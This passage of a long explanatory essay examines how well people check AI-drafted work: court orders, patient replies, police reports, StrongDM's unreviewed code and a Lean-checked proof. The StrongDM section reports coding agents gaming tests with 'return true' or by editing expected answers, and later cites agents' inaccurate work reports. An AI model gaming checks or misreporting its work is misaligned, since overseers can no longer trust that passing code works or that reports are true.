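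Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and that a draft decision in a securities case had gone out by mistake. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting aid, and called posting the draft a lapse in oversight. Those details come from Particle News' digest *Judges Acknowledge AI-Driven Errors in Court Orders After Grassley Inquiry*. Fox News' *Federal judges acknowledge court ruling errors* reports that both judges said the rulings had not been through their chambers' usual review.

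Wingate's order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes. It named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't parties to the case, misquoted the law, and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, according to MeriTalk. Two days later the state attorney general's office, after consulting the plaintiffs, asked the judge to clarify or correct the order, and he amended it the next day, according to Clarke County Tribune's *Senate Judiciary chairman wants answers*. He also removed the original from the public docket and gave the amended version the original's date, the newspaper reported.

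Grassley was less charitable, saying in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that the judges had "approved" the inaccurate orders. If a judge read and approved a draft, the review failed, whereas nobody decided to trust a draft that was issued before its review, much as nobody decided to run the script that wiped Guillemot's home directory. The published accounts don't establish which happened, but a careful reader who knew the case would have recognised that the named parties were wrong.

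Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, and staff must attach a printout of each cited case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI and added layers of review.

Under the printing rule, staff will discover an invented citation even if they don't intend to read the case, because they can't print a case that doesn't exist. The rule would have stopped the Georgia order. It would not reliably catch a real but irrelevant case, because somebody has to read the printout to notice. It also wouldn't have caught the errors listed in Wingate's own order, which concerned the parties, the evidence and the wording of a law, so catching those depends on the second reader.

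### Counting the cases that somebody caught

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. By November 23, 2026, it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

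Nearly all of these are court filings, such as briefs. A brief is advice to a judge and changes nothing until the judge acts on it. The Georgia case is unusual because a judge signed an order that included invented material from a brief.

The database can include only faults that people caught. Charlotin generally lists a case if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, and says that the universe of fake citations is "necessarily wider". For a fake citation to be counted, an opponent or a judge has to notice it, the court has to discuss it in a decision, and Charlotin has to find that decision. The count therefore misses any order that rests on an invented case nobody looked up, though these are the orders one would most want to know about. The database can't give a catch rate because it doesn't show how many fake citations got through.

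The same gap makes the recent trend hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin plausibly attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, but the count could also fall while the problem grew. If people filed 1,000 documents with invented material in one quarter and courts addressed 40% of them in writing, then people filed 1,300 in the next quarter and courts addressed 30%, the count would fall from 400 to 390. Courts might address a smaller share because the remaining errors are subtler or because judges have grown tired of the subject.

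Cases discovered late could also shrink the decline. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. Adding the 1,390 cases from 2026 gives 2,102, which is 232 short of the current total. Many of the remaining cases are presumably older decisions that Charlotin found later, in which case the counts for the latest quarters will grow too.

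Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He is surely right about the cases in the database, which are few compared with the number of documents people file in court, but it is harder to extend the claim to cases that aren't in the database.

Courts are better protected than most of the settings in this reference because an opponent wants to find mistakes. In a commentary that Currier quotes, the legal news site Above the Law credits opposing lawyers and diligent judges with catching fake cases before they do real damage. The site had expected trouble when a litigant without a lawyer missed a fake case and a busy judge signed the other side's order. This protection is weakest when the opponent has no lawyer or doesn't know about the lawsuit, as the wife in Georgia apparently didn't when the original divorce went through.

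### Doctors who sent faulty drafts

Patients are badly placed to catch errors in a doctor's message, as an opponent in court might, because they asked the question without knowing the answer. If the doctor misses an error, it may go unnoticed until the patient's condition gets worse.

More than 100 American health systems use AI to help staff answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested how well doctors check such drafts. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained an error:

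- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor corrected all four, and five spotted the child's ketoacidosis.

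Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unchanged, and typically another five or six edited it but left the error in. Those who edited it had evidently read at least part of the message, and some of those who sent it unchanged may have read it too and thought it was fine. The experiment is therefore good evidence that doctors send faulty drafts, but weaker evidence that they don't read them.

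With a catch rate of one-third, the formula allows the system to make only 1.5 times as many serious errors as patients could accept. If they could accept one seriously wrong reply in 10,000, the system could produce about one in 6,700. That is close to the figure for the programmers who resolved 39% of silent defects, although the faults and the people were different.

After the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Their opinion had some basis, since most of the drafts they had seen were sound. But 22% of the drafts contained an error, and the doctors missed many of these. They might be even less alert if errors were rarer.

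The study was a small simulation, so nobody's health was at stake. A doctor at work might know the patient, or might be more tired and rushed than the volunteers were. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the results can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes writing from scratch or caught more mistakes in a nurse's draft.

Records from real clinics suggest that doctors don't automatically send AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 staff at a New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low in real pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. According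 to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), a Dartmouth-led study of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts often missed the clinical context.

These three findings are evidence against the idea that doctors routinely send drafts unread, but they don't show that doctors catch a high share of the errors. Doctors can easily reject a draft that is too long or off the point. The dangerous drafts are those that look good enough to keep, and none of the findings measures how many errors remained in the messages doctors sent.

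Human review can work much better on other kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes nonsense of a sentence, which helps the reader notice it. Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Two of Biro's four errors were omissions. But at least 13 doctors also missed the misspelled drug name, so the kind of error can't be the whole explanation.

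In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used generative AI reported reviewing an average of 70% of the drafted text line by line. They checked less if they trusted the tools more, and more if they had seen errors. The researchers point out that an experienced user might sensibly concentrate on the risky passages and skim the rest. This works only if the user can tell which passages are risky, and a reply that describes ketoacidosis as a stomach bug would look safe.

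### How little people read before AI

People signed documents unread long before AI could draft them. The best measurements come from software licences, the contracts buyers accept when they purchase or install a program. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

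Showing people the licence without requiring an extra click doesn't seem to make them much more likely to read it. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* looked at about 2,500 people who had to pass a licence screen while installing a program. Half of them spent six seconds or less on it. The article assumes that reading the licence would take at least two minutes.

Buyers have decent reasons not to read the terms. They can't change them, and most of the events the terms cover will never happen. Buyers also seem to read more when the risk is higher. In an earlier version of the study, Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of suspicious-looking products such as free software. They may have relied on a company's reputation when it was well known.

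A judge's trust in a lawyer is similar. Before chatbots, a lawyer who cited a non-existent case in a proposed order had usually either made a clumsy mistake or committed fraud, which could end a career. Judges could therefore sign such orders without looking up the cases and rarely come to harm. In terms of the formula, *c* may have been low all along, and the arrangement worked because *h*, the share of harmful drafts, was tiny. Generative AI raises *h* by making it easy to invent a case by accident, so the old level of checking is no longer good enough.

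I think this explains the Georgia case better than the idea that AI made the judge careless, because nothing in the appeal decision suggests that he or she used AI.

Fluent drafts may also lower *c*, since clumsy writing used to be a warning sign, and the programmers at Saarland University accepted Copilot's answers more readily than a human partner's. But the licence figures show that reading rates can be very low even without AI.

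Evidence that shoppers skip licences can't show how much of the non-reading in courts and clinics is due to AI. A shopper who skips a licence risks their own money, while a judge or doctor has a professional duty to somebody else and presumably reads more. A direct test would give doctors the same faulty drafts, telling half the doctors that AI wrote them and the other half that a nurse did. If both groups missed two-thirds of the errors, the more likely cause would be having a ready-made draft. If the group told that a nurse wrote the drafts caught many more errors, the more likely cause would be trust in the AI.

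### Planting errors to see who reads

PC Pitstop, a software company, tested whether customers read its licence by adding a clause that offered a possible reward to people who read that section and got in touch. Four months passed before someone claimed the $1,000 reward, according to *The No-Reading Problem* (2014).

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, offers police departments a similar test. Its Draft One software turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report, which the officer is supposed to correct and then submit. A department can switch on a setting called "Intentionally insert obvious errors for removal", which adds absurd sentences to the draft. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, gives the example of a sentence about a flying squirrel entering the scene.

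According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the errors appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the report, not in the preview. The officer can't submit the report or copy the draft into another system while any errors remain. Departments can also require a minimum amount of editing. In either case, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

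The planted sentence is a better check than the typed name, because an officer has to find it to remove it. Requiring a minimum amount of editing is a weaker check than it looks, because an officer could meet the requirement by rewording a few harmless sentences. Several doctors in Biro's study edited a faulty message without fixing the fault.

Axon's chief executive said that most agencies were declining the test, as Stanley reports. In Colorado, the police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge use it, while those in Arvada and Westminster have switched it off, according to Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol*. Departments buy Draft One to save time, but the test makes officers read slowly. A bug also let officers get around the safeguards on at least three occasions, according to the digital rights group EFF.

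Even when the test works, catching an absurd sentence mostly shows that the officer looked at that sentence. Real errors are less conspicuous. In a demonstration for Westword, Draft One changed a woman's name from "Martines" to "Martinez" and turned a vape pen into a "bank pen". The officer caught both errors while a reporter watched, but someone skimming for absurd sentences could easily miss them.

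Planted errors can measure a catch rate if they resemble the real ones, as in the experiment with Biro's doctors or Anthropic's test with a dangerous command. They can also help estimate how many genuine errors remain. Suppose a department plants one realistic error in each of 200 reports, and officers fix 60 of them before first trying to submit the reports. The catch rate is 30%. If the officers also fix 45 genuine errors, and those are as hard to spot as the planted ones, then the reports contained about 150 genuine errors, and about 105 remain.

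The same calculation would be badly misleading with squirrels. If officers removed 190 of 200 absurd sentences on their own, the catch rate would seem to be 95%. The 45 genuine corrections would then imply only about 47 genuine errors in total, leaving about two uncorrected. The department would conclude that its reports were nearly perfect because its officers had noticed absurd sentences.

Axon's software rejects a report until the planted errors are gone, so every submitted report has passed the test. An officer who didn't read the report at first learns from the rejection that errors remain. To measure whether officers read their reports, the department would have to count the planted errors each officer found before the first rejection.

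Comparing the AI's draft with the final report would also help. EFF found in 2025 that Draft One didn't keep the original draft, and an Axon manager had said the company wanted to spare its customers "disclosure headaches". Axon's 2026 guide describes a way to view original drafts and a report on keeping them. A department that keeps them can see what officers changed, though an unchanged sentence may be one the officer checked and found correct.

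Realistic planted errors carry an added risk in police work. Stanley warns that reading an AI's account can alter an officer's memory of what happened. If the software deliberately changed a green car to a blue one, an officer who missed the change might later remember a blue car and say so in court, even after the software had corrected the colour.

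## A software team that forbids human code review

One team of programmers at StrongDM is not supposed to read its code, unlike the judges, doctors and police officers in the previous section, who were all supposed to read what they signed. StrongDM sells software that controls which people and programs can access a business's systems, so a fault could let in an intruder.

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, started the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan in July 2025. They call their system a software factory, and its two rules forbid people to write or review the code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) made the method public in February 2026.

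It's hard to know how closely most teams read the code their agents write. This team forbids human review, so people catch none of the faulty code. The quality of the software depends entirely on how often the agents write faulty code and how much of it the automatic checks stop.

### Why ordinary tests were not enough

The ban on handwritten code began as a hunch. McCarthy writes that the team didn't get very far until it added tests, and that the agents then started taking shortcuts. One was to write `return true`, which makes a function give the result "true" whatever its input.

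Suppose a function has to decide whether an employee may open a file. A test checks that Alice, who works in payroll, can open the payroll file. The agent can pass it with `return true`, which gives everybody access to everything. If the team adds a test that Bob in marketing can't open the file, the agent can write a rule that admits anyone called Alice. Both tests now pass, but the function still doesn't check who works in payroll. If the agent can edit the tests, it can pass them even more easily by changing the expected answers to match its code.

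Adding more tests of this kind doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can see them and fit its code to them. Passing tests doesn't prove that code is correct even when nobody has gamed them, and it is weaker evidence still when the agent can see the tests.

### From specification to score

Work in the factory starts with a specification, a description of what the software should do. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, it can be as short as a few sentences or a screenshot. It can also be very long. The team published the specification for Attractor, its coding agent, as three documents without code. In *Building Attractor*, a discussion on the programming forum Hacker News, one person counted 6,000 to 7,000 lines in them and got a working agent by giving them to Claude.

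Agents then write the code. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares this code to the weights of an AI model, the millions or billions of numbers that training produces. Nobody can tell whether a model is good by reading its weights, so people judge it by what it does, and the team judges its code the same way.

The team tests its software with *scenarios*, which are stories about a user trying to get something done from start to finish. In an invented example, a new accountant asks for the payroll spreadsheet in the chat service Slack, a manager agrees, and the accountant opens the file. The team often stores the scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. AI developers similarly hold back some data from training so they can test a model on new examples. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, likens the team's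 approach to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but works well.

Running the accountant's story thousands of times on the real Slack would hit usage limits and cost money, so the team had agents build replicas of Slack, Google Docs, Drive and Sheets, the sign-in service Okta and the task tracker Jira. As Willison understood it, the agents received each service's full public documentation and wrote a program that imitated the service. As a check, Taylor required each replica to work with the most popular of the ready-made code libraries that programmers usually use to connect to the real service. A screenshot that Willison published shows simulated new employees introducing themselves one after another in the Slack replica.

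A replica that works with these libraries probably gives answers in the right form. It could still differ from the real service in ways the libraries don't reveal, and the real service can change after the agents copy it.

Finally, a language model judges whether each run would probably have satisfied the user. The *satisfaction* score is the share of runs it accepts, so 2,940 of 3,000 runs gives a score of 98%. The team prefers this to a pass or fail because much of its software contains AI and doesn't behave identically every time. The results go back to the agents, which revise the code until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

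The method uses a lot of computing. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison put that at $20,000 a month per engineer and wrote that the method would be far less interesting at that price.

### What 3,000 clean runs can show

McCarthy says the replicas let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour. Suppose it runs 3,000, drawn independently from the situations that users really meet, and none fails. If the software fails in a share *p* of those situations, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

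(1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the software failed more often than about one time in 1,000, the team would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The true rate could be much lower, or zero. A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of clean runs, which also gives the number of runs needed for a stricter bound:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 3,000 runs an hour |
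|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 6 weeks |

This is far more testing than any person could do by hand. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the programmers who missed silent defects often just reran the supplied example. But the calculation depends on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

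The scenarios have to resemble real use. A situation that comes up once in 100,000 uses has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 runs.

The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs are 30 stories with 100 small variations each, and the variations of a story always succeed or fail together, the team has done only 30 tests. The upper bound is then about 10%.

The bound assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 0.2%. If it always accepts a certain kind of failure, a clean result gives no upper bound on how common that kind is.

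The factory's agents keep revising the code until the hidden scenarios pass, so a clean result is partly due to the stopping rule. Even if the agents never see the scenarios, each round of feedback gives them some information about what the scenarios contain. To claim the 0.1% bound, the team would need 3,000 scenarios that played no part in the revisions, and it would need to repeat the test after any substantial change to the code.

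### Faults that the scenarios could miss

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* appeared two days after StrongDM's announcement. Its main technical objection is that the same kind of system writes and judges the code. Human testers are useful partly because their assumptions differ from the programmer's, but two copies of one model may share the same assumptions.

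Suppose the specification says that managers can approve access for their department, and the agent writes code that lets managers approve their own requests. If the judge interprets the rule the same way, it will count a run as a success when a manager asks for a file and gets it. Extra runs don't solve this problem. If ten of 3,000 runs fail and the judge misses one failure in ten at random, it will almost certainly report some of them, but it will report none if all ten come from misreading the rule and the judge makes the same mistake.

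The objection is sound, but a judge that shares some of the builder's blind spots can still be much better than the available humans. Anthropic's command classifier comes from the same company as the agent it supervises, yet it stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

A team can also use a script instead of a language model to decide whether a program passes its tests. Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, describes having an agent write tests in ordinary language before it writes the code, then turn them into a fixed script that queries the finished program. The script can't hallucinate a pass, though Bouchery adds that the verdict is "only as good as the test". This method works for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a given user can open the payroll file, but is harder to apply to software that outputs a paragraph of text.

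Security faults are a more serious problem, because user stories mostly describe people trying to do their jobs. The accountant's story checks that the right person can get in, but not whether anyone else can.

A recent fault at the data company Snowflake is a good example. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026), a commercial newsletter, recounts it from a report in The Register. In June 2026, a change to one of Snowflake's public projects removed a safety step from a program that printed the titles of incoming problem reports. The program then put each title straight into a command, so a title written as code would run as code. Normal titles still printed correctly, so any number of stories about honest users would have passed. Five days later, an AI agent from the security firm Wiz submitted a malicious title and obtained a token that let it read some of Snowflake's internal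 projects. Snowflake fixed the flaw the same day and found no other intruder.

Goldsmith assumes that a person approved this change, which is likely but not documented in detail. If so, human review also missed the flaw. An AI tool co-authored the change, but Wiz couldn't tell whether the tool introduced the flaw or only failed to catch it.

Teams can write scenarios about attackers, and StrongDM's principles list "adversarial use" among the things to feed into testing. Even so, a bound of 0.1% gives little assurance against an attacker, because it covers how often ordinary users run into a fault by chance. An attacker can search for the fault and then trigger it every time.

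The Stanford analysis also argues that existing legal frameworks are based on the assumption that "someone, somewhere, looked at the work". If the software fails, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller is liable. StrongDM can truthfully tell customers how it checked the product, but no industry standard defines what satisfaction score is good enough. The usual contract terms still disclaim liability in the same words that were used when people read the code.

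The analysis slightly overstates its case when it says that no human wrote the tests. StrongDM writes on its blog that people define what the system should do and which scenarios it must handle. McCarthy's account suggests that AI generates at least some of the scenarios, which people then select and shape. People also decide to release the product. So although nobody may have looked at the code, identifiable people looked at the evidence that it worked, and a court could ask whether that evidence was good enough.

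### The argument that reading was never reliable

The best-known defender of not reading AI-generated code is Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write readable code. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes his post of July 23, 2026, in which he announced that he no longer read any of his agents' code and called this the only way to benefit from their productivity. Instead, he put the agents under "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests and measures of code quality, and had "very high confidence" in the code that passed.

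One of the constraints was *mutation testing*, which checks the tests themselves. A program makes small changes to the code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and checks whether any test then fails. If the tests catch 180 of 200 changes, their catch rate for such faults is 90%. Mutation testing can reveal that no test covers back-to-back classes in the same room, the case that eleven of twelve programmers got wrong in the experiment with planted faults. But someone still has to know the right answer for that case. Mutation testing can also only alter existing code, so it is a poor way to discover that the agent left out a feature.

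Martin also compared the agents' code to the output of a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. He doesn't read that output either, according to Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026). Kindel makes the same comparison in *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026) and reports building or upgrading five products in 120 days without seeing any of their code. A commenter replied that a compiler is reproducible, while an agent can write different code each time from the same specification. This difference matters because programmers can trust a compiler on the evidence of millions of earlier uses, whereas a good test result for one version of an agent's code is only weak evidence about the next version.

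Neither Kindel nor Martin stopped reading altogether. Kindel reads the specification most carefully and reads test plans "with far more suspicion" than he ever read code. Goldsmith reports that in August, Martin was having agents audit one another's work and advised people to read the audits very carefully, especially the parts about what the agent had not done. Both had moved their attention from code to plain-language documents. Reading these is easier, which fits the weak version of the claim about format, but relying on them is risky if they are wrong. In the study by Yang and colleagues, over a third of the agents' work reports were wrong.

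By mid-September Martin had changed his mind again. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes him as saying that agents had improved so much while he was building his system of checks that they no longer needed it, and might not need "any but the most liberal" of such systems. Some readers took this as a retreat, and Martin had retreated from the checks, but he had not gone back to reading the code.

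In terms of the formula, Martin argued in July that *c* was high and in September that *h* had become low. The September claim could be true, and he would have had good reason to believe it if his checks had stopped finding faults. But Fowler complains that Martin's posts were "frustratingly light on detail", and Martin published no count of what the checks caught. His July post therefore no longer gives much support to StrongDM's approach, which depends on elaborate checks.

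Seemann's argument is more careful. His first reaction to Martin's post was to ask how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but he then realised that reading had never established this. Programmers often misread their own code, and reviewers miss many bugs, even though some research ranks code review among the better ways to find them. In his view, the important thing is to make predictions about the software that tests could prove wrong, and to get the results quickly. He argues that an automated process only needs to be better than the human one. He sees no inherent barrier to this, but doesn't claim that it has happened yet.

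He is right that perfection is the wrong standard. Dissanayake's programmers were free to read the code and still missed most of the silent defects. But that doesn't show that scenarios catch more. To compare the two, someone would have to test both on the same realistic planted faults and count how many each caught. StrongDM could easily run the scenario half of this test, since an agent could plant a few hundred faults in finished code overnight.

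Even if the scenarios caught more faults than human review, that wouldn't justify a ban on reading the code. The two checks could catch different faults, in which case using both would catch more than either alone. The real argument for a ban, as Martin's first post made clear, is that reading everything would use up most of the time that agents save. That argument doesn't apply to reading a few hundred lines that control who gets access to what.

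Leaving code unread is easiest to justify when its output can be checked against many known correct answers. *Software 2.0* describes another security-critical project whose developer doesn't read the code. The program works out the structure of shell commands, and the developer tests it on large collections of commands with known expected results. The task is narrow and easy to verify, and the developer also owns the main program that uses it, so soon learns of mistakes. Access management for a whole company has none of these advantages to the same degree.

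### What has happened since February

Soon after the announcement, outsiders read some of the factory's code. The team had released CXDB, a system of about 32,000 lines of code for storing agents' conversations. One Hacker News commenter spent a few minutes on a few files and found places where the program ignored legitimate errors and carried on. The commenter listed several likely bugs but didn't know the program well enough to be certain. Someone else reported that the instructions referred to a ready-made Docker package that didn't seem to exist.

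A member of the team thanked the commenter and promised to "set some agents loose" on the code. The team member explained that the team had decided to release CXDB only days earlier, so it hadn't yet put the code through its full process, and conceded that human experts could still generally do better than the models.

This is weak evidence about the factory as a whole, but it is informative about the method. An ignored error is the kind of fault that a person can spot by reading the code but that scenarios tend to miss, because the program appears to work. However, a single scenario in which a new user follows the instructions would have exposed the missing package.

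Delinea (2026), which also sells access-control software, announced on March 5 that it had completed its purchase of StrongDM. The sale is not evidence for or against the published method, since a team member wrote on Hacker News in February that the two companies had signed the agreement in January.

Some of the factory's output seems to have reached a commercial security product. StrongDM's *Factory* lists an identity system called StrongDM ID among the things the AI team built, on a page that describes every artifact as the work of models. Two weeks after the purchase, Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea that works with StrongDM ID. People may have reviewed or rewritten the code before it went on sale. None of the companies' announcements gives defect or security incident counts, so they don't show whether unread code has performed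 better or worse in use than reviewed code.

Yubico presents the joint product as a way to make "AI Software Factories" accountable. Before a factory's code goes live, a particular person has to authorise the release with a physical key. The key proves who approved the release and that they were present, but they can approve it without reading the code.

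## A machine-checked proof too long to read

Unlike StrongDM's scenarios, which cover only a sample of situations, a mathematical proof has to cover every case, and software can check it step by step. Passing this check can give people good reason to accept a proof that nobody has read.

One example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's AI, Claude. He released it on November 20, 2026, without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in a language called Lean. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Someone reading ten lines of the code a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 14 years to finish. Experts in Lean rightly certified the proof as correct the next day.

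Bernhard Riemann put forward the hypothesis in 1859. It is about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. He proposed that every input at which the function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly 1/2.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. Its main library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of checked mathematics. Here is a very small theorem with its proof:

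```
theorem other_way_round (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that if `p` and `q` are any two claims, and `h` is a proof that both are true, then `q` and `p` are both true. The second line is the proof, which combines the half of `h` that proves `q` with the half that proves `p`, in that order. If the author had written `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, Lean would have rejected the proof, because the first half would prove `p` where the statement requires `q`.

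A fairly small program called the *kernel* makes the final check. It applies fixed rules to every step, and each step may use only definitions, axioms and theorems that the kernel has already accepted. How plausible the argument sounds has no effect on the result, so nobody has to trust the author, provided the kernel works.

By the formula *h* ≤ *t* / (1 − *c*), a catch rate of 99.99% is enough for someone who can tolerate one invalid proof getting through per 10,000 attempts, even if every attempt is invalid. But mathematicians see only the accepted proofs, so they need a stricter check. If an AI makes 999 invalid attempts for each valid proof, and the kernel wrongly accepts one invalid attempt in a million, about one accepted proof in 1,000 will be invalid.

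### What people still have to read or trust

The kernel establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement. People still have to read or trust four other things:

- the statement itself
- the definitions behind the words in the statement
- the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof
- the kernel and the software that runs it

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is short. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines for all five theorems in the release, which also cover related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The theorem about the zeta function uses a definition from Mathlib, which says that a complex number `s` has real part 1/2 if it meets three conditions:

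| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | The zeta function equals zero at `s` |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | `s` is not −2, −4, −6 or any further negative even number |
| `s ≠ 1` | `s` is not 1 |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | Conclusion: the real part of `s` is 1/2 |

The condition `s ≠ 1` shows why the definitions matter. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so Mathlib's zeta function has an artificial value at 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how Loeffler first announced the formal statement without this condition, and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the artificial value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. The value is about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference. People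 had to notice the danger because the kernel accepts any definition that follows its rules.

Other statements are far harder to read. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups took up thousands of pages, and the company Axiom recently produced a computer-checked version. Buzzard says in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the theorem's statement in this version depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and that he hadn't met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since an error in a long definition often makes a theorem false and so impossible to prove. However, an error can also make a theorem easier to prove. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a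 rushed effort to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage.

The axioms are easier to check, because Lean can list the ones a theorem depends on. Alpöge's theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. These are, roughly, that two claims that imply each other are equal, that one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and that one can treat related objects as the same, as with 1/2 and 2/4. Checking the list is essential, because an author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line.

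### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*<sup>k</sup> + *y*<sup>k</sup> = *z*<sup>k</sup> when *k* is a whole number of 3 or more. Buzzard gives a formal version that looks right but allows zero, because the symbol `ℕ` in Lean includes 0. Someone could use the slip to "refute" Fermat:

```
import Mathlib

theorem fermat_was_wrong :
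    ¬ ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The proof assumes that the equation never holds, then sets *x*, *y* and *z* to 0 and *k* to 3. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the assumption is false. The reasoning is valid, but it refutes a claim Fermat never made, since his was about positive integers. The theorem's name is therefore misleading, but the kernel doesn't check whether a theorem's name matches its statement.

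A Lean expert would spot this mistake immediately. It would be harder to spot two conditions, buried in thousands of lines of definitions, that no number can meet at once. Any statement about all numbers that meet both conditions is then true, because there are no such numbers, and its proof can be very short.

People can also describe a correct formal statement wrongly. The website Artificial Wasteland audited the 26 Lean files behind its own articles, and all passed six kernels. But the site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that 13 statements in the articles claimed more than the files proved. Coding agents' work reports had a similar problem, although Artificial Wasteland was checking its own work and corrected the text.

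### How experts checked the proof

On November 21, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The certification follows four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

| Question | What the communities found |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted |
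| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

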